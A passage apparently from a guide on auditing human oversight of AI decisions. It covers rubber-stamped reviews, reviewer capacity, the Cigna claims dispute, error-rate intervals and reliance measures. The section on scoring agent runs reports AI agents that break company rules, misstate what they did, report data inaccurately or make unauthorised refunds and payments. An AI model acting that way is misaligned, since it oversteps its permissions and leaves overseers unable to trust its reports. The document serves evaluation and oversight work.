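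The objection is a good one. Suppose staff open 100% of an AI's proposed refusals in January, 80% in May and 45% in September. The policy lists them as approvers throughout, and a five-level scale wouldn't show the change until someone decided that they had stopped being approvers. But HAIG gives auditors little to measure with. Engin acknowledges that its three dimensions lack validated measures and that nobody has yet tested the framework by following real deployments over time.

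An auditor needs a level to decide pass or fail, but can also record the change by noting the measured share of outputs that a person examined. The threshold should be explicit and agreed in advance. For example, the AI could count as making the refusals itself if staff open fewer than 95% of them.

### Establishing the real level

The auditor needs the settings that determine what the AI can do without a person, including its permissions, the actions that trigger a request, and what happens when nobody answers. The auditor also needs logs of what the AI did, including the share of outputs that took effect with no human action, the share where the reviewer opened the underlying material, and how long she had it open. Opening a file doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, but closing it after eight seconds when it takes three minutes to read is good evidence that she didn't.

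These figures can differ sharply within one use case, as a hiring example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows. An employer's tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can also open the candidate's answers. She was trained to review every score, but she starts with the greens, may look at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

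The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding. Both could be using the same software under the same policy. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with also believed they had only decision support. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff said they automated rejections entirely.

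Suppose an auditor finds in the log that the tool rated 1,000 applicants: 150 green, 250 amber and 600 red. The manager opened the answers of all the greens, 100 of the ambers and 12 of the reds. She opened only 2% of the reds, so the tool in effect rejected the other 588 by itself. An auditor who looked only at the overall share of files opened, 26%, would miss this. The auditor should therefore record an autonomy level for each route through the workflow, and judge the use case by the route where the AI has the most autonomy over a decision that can hurt someone.

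### When people approve less as they gain experience

The actual level of autonomy can also drift without any change of policy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An organisation's assessment of its programmers' oversight in their first month could therefore be badly wrong by their sixth.

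Anthropic thinks these users still oversee the agent. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The company believes beginners approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The programmer Willison agrees at least that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

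This is plausible, and an auditor shouldn't treat every fall in approvals as a failure. But the interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching for errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. None of the figures measure how many of the agent's mistakes users missed.

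Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release. The shift from approving to monitoring may go less well where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. An auditor who finds widespread automatic approval should record that the reviewers have moved from approving to monitoring, and then ask for evidence of the monitoring. That evidence should show whether anyone had the agent's work on screen while it ran, and whether people who interrupted did so before the action they wanted to prevent.

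The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is better read as an upper limit. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes eight that nobody can undo, and the auditor most needs to know whether a person was involved in those eight.

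### How much oversight the harm calls for

The AI Act gives no formula for matching oversight to risk and autonomy. A usable rule can start from four questions about a wrong output:

- Severity: how badly could it hurt someone?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the harm, and at what cost?
- Speed: how soon does the harm become permanent?
- Detectability: who would notice the mistake, and when?

The last three questions combine into a test of whether it is safe to let the AI act first and have a person check afterwards. For serious harm, checking afterwards is enough only if

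time to notice + time to put it right < time until the harm is permanent.

Suppose a bank's AI freezes accounts when it suspects fraud. A customer usually notices within an hour, when a shop refuses her card, and staff need three hours to lift the freeze. The first lasting harm, a missed rent payment, comes after a day. The bank can usually reverse a mistaken freeze well before then, so it can let the AI freeze accounts without prior approval. If the AI also releases large transfers, which nobody can recover after ten minutes, a staff check every evening comes too late, so someone has to approve those transfers before they go out.

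The times should come from slow cases as well as typical ones. A customer who is in hospital may not notice a frozen account for three days, and could miss a rent payment. The bank could have its own staff check every freeze within a few hours, so the time to notice no longer depends on the customer.

| A wrong output would be | Oversight required |
|---|---|
| Serious, and nobody could put it right in time | A person approves each output before it takes effect |
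| Serious, but someone would notice and put it right in time | A person monitors the AI, and can stop it and reverse what it did |
| Minor, and easy to notice and undo | Occasional samples, and a way for people to complain |
| Minor each time, but hard to notice | Regular samples compared with independently established answers, because small errors add up |
| Serious, and reviewers could not recognise it from what they see | A person does the task herself, or reviewers get the information they lack before the AI is used |

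The last row covers cases where approval would be a formality. Asking a reviewer to approve every output adds no protection if she can't tell a wrong output from a right one. Other tasks require the AI to act faster than anyone can judge, such as blocking a card payment while the customer waits at the till. Prior approval is impossible for these tasks, so the organisation should restrict the AI to actions that someone can undo. For instance, it can let the AI block a payment but not close the account.

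Feng and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a design perspective. They consider the operator role suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role suited to tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. They think the risks of making the user only an observer outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and in tasks where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

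### Too little oversight and too much

Comparing the required oversight with the real oversight can reveal a mismatch in either direction. The use cases below are invented.

| Use case | Possible harm | Real oversight | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screens job applicants | A qualified person loses a job and never learns why | Manager rejects low scorers without opening their files | Too little |
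| Agent emails binding price quotes | The company must honour a wrong price | A manager reads a sample each Friday | Too little |
| Agent edits a test copy of a program | A programmer restores the old version in a minute | A programmer approves every edit | Too much |
| AI sorts letters by department | A letter arrives a day late | A clerk checks a sample each week | Matches |

Too much oversight uses up attention that reviewers need elsewhere. If a programmer gets 200 requests to edit test files and five to delete data that customers rely on, all in the same small window, she has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Removing the 200 test-file requests would make it easier for her to examine the five deletion requests properly.

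Anthropic warns regulators against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic makes the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, unless the employer applies the safeguards for automated decisions. These positions are compatible because Anthropic is discussing the agent's individual actions, while the ICO is concerned with the decision that follows. An agent might take 400 steps, such as opening files and searching for dates, to prepare a recommendation about one applicant. A recruiter could let it do this unsupervised and still study the evidence before she decides. The auditor should say whether the organisation is asking people to review the agent's actions or the decisions about candidates.

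### Whether reviewers have enough time

A use case can have the right kind of oversight on paper and too few people to carry it out. Checking this takes one multiplication:

hours of review needed = number of requests × minutes per request ÷ 60.

If an agent sends 300 approval requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the reviews take ten hours, which is longer than one reviewer's eight-hour day. A reviewer with five hours a day for reviewing can check 150 requests properly, so the organisation needs two. If one such reviewer answers all 300, she has one minute for each, half the time a proper check takes.

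To get the two-minute figure, the auditor should time a few competent reviewers as they thoroughly check a sample of cases with no queue waiting. The figure must not come from the log of current decisions. If reviewers already rush, the log will show reviews taking 20 seconds, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that one person has ample time. The sample should include difficult cases in proportion to how often they occur. If 270 requests take one minute each and 30 take 11, the average is two minutes, but a reviewer who allows two minutes for every request will cut short the 30 that most need her attention.

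Reviewers can also fall behind at busy times, even when they have enough hours for the daily total. Suppose 120 of the 300 requests arrive between nine and ten in the morning. They need four hours of work, so two reviewers will take two hours to clear them. That delay is fine if requests wait for an answer, but if the system approves a request automatically after 30 minutes, many will take effect before anyone has seen them.

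Failing this test is strong evidence that oversight is inadequate, because even diligent reviewers can't do ten hours of review in five. Passing it is much weaker evidence that oversight is adequate, since reviewers with plenty of time may spend it on something else, or look carefully and still miss the error.

### Cigna's claim reviews

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows the risk of having one doctor sign a great many decisions. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system named PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis, and flags the claim if the two don't match Cigna's list. Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, then sign the denials. According to internal documents seen by the reporters, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022,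 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 at a time in ten seconds.

Cigna disputes this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. It also says that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment, and that a doctor can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors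 looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to an auditor, who would want to know in any case what the doctors' signatures added. The capacity test can help without relying on the disputed average. ProPublica reported that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had at most 9.5 seconds for each claim. That may be long enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list. It is not long enough to read a patient's records and form a medical judgement. (Cigna did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions about these numbers.)

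Under the matching rule, PxDx's two halves need different oversight. Automatic payment does the patient no harm, so it needs little review. A wrong denial can leave her with a bill for a few hundred dollars. She can appeal, but ProPublica cites a company document estimating that only 5% of people would. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, won only after an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after his blood test. An organisation can't rely on appeals to correct its errors if hardly anyone appeals, so an auditor would want someone independent to examine a sample of the denials that patients didn't appeal.

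Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, but let three patients argue that the company had breached its duty to act in its members' interests. Two could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that letting an algorithm decide as long as "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the insurance plan. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims.

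According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the other three plaintiffs could not pursue those claims about PxDx. Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims, since each PxDx denial produces a special letter and their files contained none. The plaintiffs had no evidence to counter this. People outside a company can rarely tell which route their case took, so an auditor needs the company's record of the route for every case.

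The parties were still gathering evidence in late August 2026. One more plaintiff left the case that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients as a class, and proposed that written arguments on that request run until March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

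## Measuring how reliable the AI is on the cases people review

Suppose a claims handler at a travel insurer accepts 97% of an AI's recommendations to pay or refuse a claim. If only 80% of the recommendations are right, she accepts at least 17 wrong ones for every 100 she reviews. An auditor therefore has to know the AI's reliability before judging her trust in it.

The auditor has to measure the AI's reliability on the cases people review. A vendor's accuracy figure describes other customers' cases, and even an insurer's own overall figure can mislead. If an insurer's AI handles 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, its overall error rate is 1%. But suppose it settles 9,500 of those claims by itself and sends human handlers the 500 with the lowest confidence scores. If 50 of the errors are among those 500, the handlers face an error rate of 10%, and a handler who has heard that the AI is "99%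 accurate" will check too little. The auditor should sample the other 9,500 claims separately, since no handler will catch the errors there.

### Defining errors and finding them

The auditor and the insurer first agree on what counts as an error. For example, a recommendation could count as wrong if it conflicts with the policy's terms, given the documents on file when the AI made it. They also need to decide whether a correct refusal with the wrong reason is an error.

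Some errors cost more than others. Suppose the AI makes 12 errors in 400 claims: nine wrong payments averaging £60 and three wrong refusals averaging £900. The refusals are a quarter of the errors but account for £2,700 of the £3,240 total. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight rule violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. An auditor should likewise report the worst errors separately.

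Next, a computer picks claims at random from a period long enough to include busy and quiet weeks. Managers shouldn't choose the claims, and complaints can't replace the sample, because many people never complain.

Experts then decide each sampled claim from the same documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the handler's decision, because these could sway them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, and took the majority view of five workers as the right answer. When the workers labelled unaided, GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against their answers (F1 penalises both wrong and missed labels, and 1 is perfect). The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the answers of other workers who had seen them as suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists,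 so experts applying clear rules may be harder to sway, but hiding the recommendation takes little effort and prevents it from influencing them.

### The error rate and its margin

Twelve errors in 400 claims give an error rate of 3%. Another random 400 might have contained eight errors or 17, so the auditor also needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for right-or-wrong data. With *p* for the share of wrong cases, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

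(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

If auditors find 12 errors in 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.7% to 5.2%. If they drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7% here. It is unreliable when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the error rate were certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it at a rate usually within 2.5 percentage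 points of 95%.

If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, an estimate known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1−*p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A sample of 300 claims with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Auditors should use the interval to judge whether the AI meets its target. If the insurer will tolerate an error rate of up to 4%, the sample of 400 doesn't show that the AI meets the target, because the true rate could be 5%. A sample of 1,600 with 48 errors has the same 3% rate, but its interval is 2.3% to just under 4%, so the AI would pass. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. The ICO suggests that organisations return to manual review if automated decisions fall outside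 their tolerance.

These formulas assume the cases are independent. If 60 of the 400 claims come from one cancelled flight, a single misread clause could produce dozens of errors, and the true margin of error is wider than the formulas give. The auditor can sample one claim per event or use a method designed for grouped data.

The auditor has to repeat the calculation for each type of case. Suppose customers sent photographed receipts with 40 of the 400 claims, and eight of the 12 errors were in those 40 claims.

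| Claims | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 360 with digital receipts | 4 | 1.1% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| 40 with photographed receipts | 8 | 20% | 10% to 35% |

The 40 claims with photographed receipts give only a rough estimate of their error rate, so the auditor might draw 200 claims of each type instead. To get the overall error rate, the auditor then has to weight each type's rate by its real share of claims. If the two types make up 90% and 10% of claims and have error rates of 1% and 20%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 10.5%.

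### What a headline score leaves out

Published test scores may be a poor substitute for measuring reliability on the cases people review, because a model can score well on single tries and still answer inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a family counted only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all, the same five averaged 85.8%.

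Occasional errors lower a model's score more on the stricter measure, which requires four right answers, than on a single try. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six runs scores 83% on a single try. It scores 33% on the stricter measure, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs leave out the wrong answer. The stricter measure can therefore separate models with similar single-try scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

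About half of the models' shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Running the AI twice and comparing the answers can expose the occasional errors but not the ones it makes every time. An insurer should care about both, since two customers with the same claim should get the same answer. To check whether they do, the auditor can run 50 of the sampled claims several times each, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different name or document order, and count how often the recommendation changes.

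Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their test is harder for AI than everyday work of the same kind, and these scores don't estimate the error rate on an insurer's claims. They are more useful for deciding which kinds of cases to check. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure for text questions but 64% to 89% for questions with images, which is a good reason to check photographed receipts separately.

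A score also applies only to one version of a model with particular settings. On the strict measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% when set to reason at length and 63.1% at low effort. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The version can change without the customer doing anything, as when Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The auditor should record the date, version, settings and instructions with every reliability figure, and treat the figure as out of date once any of them changes. Running the new version on the old 400 claims is a quick first check, because the experts' answers already exist. The auditor should then test it on a fresh sample, since the claims change too.

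### When the right answer is missing or disputed

Counting handlers' correct overrides understates the AI's error rate. If the AI makes 12 errors in 400 cases and a handler catches five, the count gives an error rate of 1.25% instead of 3%.

Later corrections also miss many errors. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 refusals to authorise care and 250 refusals to pay by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans within the public Medicare programme. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. HHS OIG found that 13% of the refusals to authorise care concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The insurers had reversed only about 3%, according to Advisory Board (2022). The study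 wasn't about AI, but an auditor can copy its method and should improve it by mixing in some approved cases, because experts who receive only refusals know what the insurer decided.

Even an expert can't always tell whether the AI was right, because some decisions prevent anyone from observing the true outcome. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In an example from *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if it releases him. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the problem of selective labels. Suppose a lender follows its AI's advice on 1,000 applicants, accepts 700 and sees 35 default. The AI made at least 35 mistakes, and it made 335 if all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. Its error rate is therefore between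 3.5% and 33.5%, and the 5% default rate among accepted applicants doesn't narrow that range.

Statisticians can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid by assuming they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar records. This assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they saw but didn't record, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. Without the assumption, the paper's method can generally give only a range of possible answers. A lender could learn more by granting loans to a small random share of the applicants its AI would reject, if it can bear the losses. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether the rejections followed the lender's rules, but should not claim to know who would have repaid.

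Experts also make mistakes and disagree. In the final set of original questions that Kelly and colleagues used, people working alone were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every miss to the person rather than the question. Answer keys can be faulty too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers, but dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. Dropping these tasks significantly raised the agents' measured accuracy.

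Two experts should decide each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The auditor should have a sample of the cases where the AI and the experts agree rechecked, as well as those where they differ, because rechecking only the differences can lower the AI's measured error rate but never raise it. If some disputes have no clear answer, the report can give a range. For example, if 12 of 400 cases are clear errors and 20 are disputed, the sample's error rate is between 3% and 8%.

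Using another AI as the judge is cheaper than hiring experts, but its errors carry over into the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on an AI judge's raw scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. Auditors can correct for this by having people label some of the same cases and adjusting the estimate by the difference. Suppose an AI judge marks 2% of 5,000 recommendations as wrong. On a random 300 of them, it finds six errors (2%) and the experts find 12 (4%). The corrected estimate is 2% + (4% − 2%) = 4%. The experts' sample still has to be large enough to measure that difference well.

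### Scoring an agent's chain of actions

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so small error rates add up. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the task, the agent succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the auditor should measure the success rate of whole runs instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

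An agent can also reach the correct end result through a bad process. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. They counted a run as a success only if it reached the right end state and passed six more checks. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that reached the right end state failed at least one of these checks. On the shop tasks, adding the checks lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%.

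An AI judge made these checks. People reviewed all 131 airline successes it had marked as improper and confirmed about 94% of them, but this doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Newer models probably do better, since Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations in the most recent ones they tested. The checks treat a misstated baggage rule as seriously as an unauthorised refund, so an auditor should separate serious breaches from minor ones beforehand.

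An agent can depart from the expected path without breaking a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an agent that correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate flights but never reloaded the bookings to confirm the cancellations. The omission matters because a command can fail without warning. But the expected check came from a plan generated by the researchers' own evaluation tool, so an auditor should find out whether the airline requires it before calling the omission a breach. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes an agent that reached a perfect result after a long series of irrelevant searches. The searches broke no rule, but they wasted money, and the same approach may not work next time.

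Some methods combine the result and the path in one number. *GroundEval* (2026) gives each a weight, then lowers the total as the share of violations rises, so that a run with 50% violations keeps a quarter of its score. This can hide a single grave act. One unauthorised payment among 50 actions is a violation rate of 2%, and the run would keep 96% of its score (0.98²). It is safer to count results and serious breaches separately, as in this invented sample of 200 runs:

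| | Followed the procedure | Broke a serious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right end result | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong end result | 12 | 8 |

The agent reached the right result in 90% of runs, but did so properly in only 75%. To fill in such a table, the auditor needs the full log of each run: the instructions, every action and what it returned, and the final output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log should include what the grader saw, the scoring rules and the grader's decision, so that someone else can check the scoring. A reviewer who sees only the end result cannot spot the 30 runs in the top right cell.

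## Measuring whether trust follows reliability

Once auditors know how often the AI is right on each type of case, they can check whether reviewers rely on it more where it is more reliable. They need evidence of both what reviewers believe about the AI and what they do with its outputs, because the two can differ considerably.

### What reviewers say and what they do

A trust questionnaire asks people how much they agree with a set of statements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". Neither of these mentions a type of case, so a reviewer who finds the AI excellent on one type and poor on another can't report the difference.

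The scores are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower scores, so a low score can come from a reviewer who checks the evidence.

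Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay almost the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI most. When people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. The two groups' trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

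Questionnaires are more useful for explaining behaviour than for measuring it. If a reviewer accepts nearly everything, her answers may show whether she thinks the AI is almost always right, or thinks it is poor but has no time to check. The best questions ask for a number that the auditor can compare with the measured reliability, such as "Out of 100 requests of this type, how many does the AI get right?" Auditors can also ask reviewers to rate their trust in the AI on each case. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied such ratings from 68 nurses and doctors, alongside their decisions to accept or reject the AI's recommendations.

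An audit can benefit from asking reviewers how accurate they think they are. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI, and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. But people who had at first underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately, perhaps because they now felt superior to it.

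### Deciding twice

A reviewer whose decision matches the AI's recommendation may have followed it or reached the same conclusion independently. Researchers separate these possibilities with a two-step protocol in which the person decides before seeing the AI's output and again afterward. The auditor also needs the right answer for each case, established by experts who haven't seen either decision.

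Suppose a retailer uses an AI that recommends granting or refusing refunds. In a test, a clerk decides 200 requests by herself, sees the AI's recommendation on each, and then makes a final decision. She never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

| Her first decision | AI's recommendation | Requests | Her final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Right on all 130 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |
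| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches on 30 (right), stays on 10 (wrong) |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Stays on 8 (right), switches on 12 (wrong) |

Researchers use several measures to summarise results like these.

| Measure | Definition | Clerk's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final decisions that match the AI | 182 of 200 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which she switches to the AI's answer | 42 of 60 = 70% |
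| Over-reliance rate | Share of the AI's wrong outputs that she accepts | 22 of 30 = 73% |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of the AI's right outputs that she rejects | 10 of 170 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | When she is wrong at first and the AI is right, how often she switches | 30 of 40 = 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | When she is right at first and the AI is wrong, how often she stays | 8 of 20 = 0.40 |

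The agreement and switch fractions measure how much the clerk relies on the AI, but not whether the AI was right. The other measures depend on the choice of denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, divides both over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements. With its formulas, the clerk's over-reliance is 12 of 60, or 20%, instead of 73%. An audit report should therefore state the denominator of every rate.

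RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI's advice or her own judgment. Those cases still matter to the retailer. The clerk made ten of her mistakes before she saw that the AI had made the same ones, and training in the refund rules would probably prevent more of those ten than a warning about automation bias would.

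RAIR and RSR have to be read together. A clerk who always followed the AI would have a perfect RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. This clerk switched in 75% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong. She can tell the difference a little, but only by 15 percentage points. (Signal detection measures, which suit tests with planted errors, separate the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from a general tendency to accept them.)

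Even that small difference may be chance. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86 for her RAIR and from 0.22 to 0.61 for her RSR. Although she decided 200 requests twice, only 20 counted towards RSR, and a more reliable AI would leave even fewer. An auditor can include more cases that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Such a test gives more information per person, but reviewers who see that many errors may become warier than usual, and the team's accuracy in the test doesn't estimate its accuracy in normal work.

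The protocol also changes the work, because reviewers who normally see the AI's answer first now have to think through the case themselves before seeing it. To find out whether this matters, the auditor can have half the reviewers work in their usual way on the same cases and compare the two groups' final accuracy.

### Whether reliance differs where reliability differs

The clerk's overall figures don't show that the AI is good at requests about online orders, which have complete records, and bad at requests about shop purchases, many of which have only a paper receipt.

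| | Online orders | Shop purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 150 | 50 |
| AI right | 144 (96%) | 26 (52%) |
| Clerk right at first | 112 (75%) | 38 (76%) |
| Initial disagreements | 36 | 24 |
| AI right in those disagreements | 34 (94%) | 6 (25%) |
| Clerk switched to the AI's answer | 26 (72%) | 16 (67%) |

When she and the AI disagree, the AI is nearly always right about online orders and usually wrong about shop purchases, yet she defers to it about equally often on both. Her reliance doesn't follow the AI's reliability, even though she might answer well if asked only how accurate it is overall.

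An organisation would be mistaken to set a target of following the AI as often as it is right, such as following an AI with 70% accuracy 70% of the time. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and a clerk cannot tell which 70. If she always follows it, she gets 70 right. If she follows it in 70 disagreements picked at random, she can expect to get 49 of those right and nine of the other 30, or 58 in all.

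She should instead follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, given everything she can see about the case. In the example, this means nearly always following it on online orders and rarely on shop purchases. The right choice depends on her accuracy as well as the AI's. If an AI gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, an expert gets 99% right, and they make their mistakes independently, the AI will be right in only about 8% of their disagreements, so the expert should usually keep her own answer.

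The rule changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong refund, a clerk who would otherwise grant the refund should refuse it on the AI's advice only if that advice is more than 75% likely to be right.

Under this rule, if the AI's mistakes on online orders have no visible pattern, the clerk does best by always following the AI, which means accepting all its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody can detect the AI's errors, people should always rely on whichever party performs better on average. A low RSR therefore shows that a reviewer offers little protection against the AI's errors, though it doesn't prove that she is careless. A retailer that promises its customers a human check needs to know how little protection that check provides.

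Reviewers can follow the rule only if they know where the AI is weak. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Information about how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants who decided better did not report a better understanding of the system, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the improvement.

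### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis identify three ways that researchers classify reliance. The traditional view is based on the AI's advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, adds the person's first decision and covers only cases where that decision differed from the AI's advice. The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, is based on whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse. The table applies their labels to every possible combination.

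| First decision | AI | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
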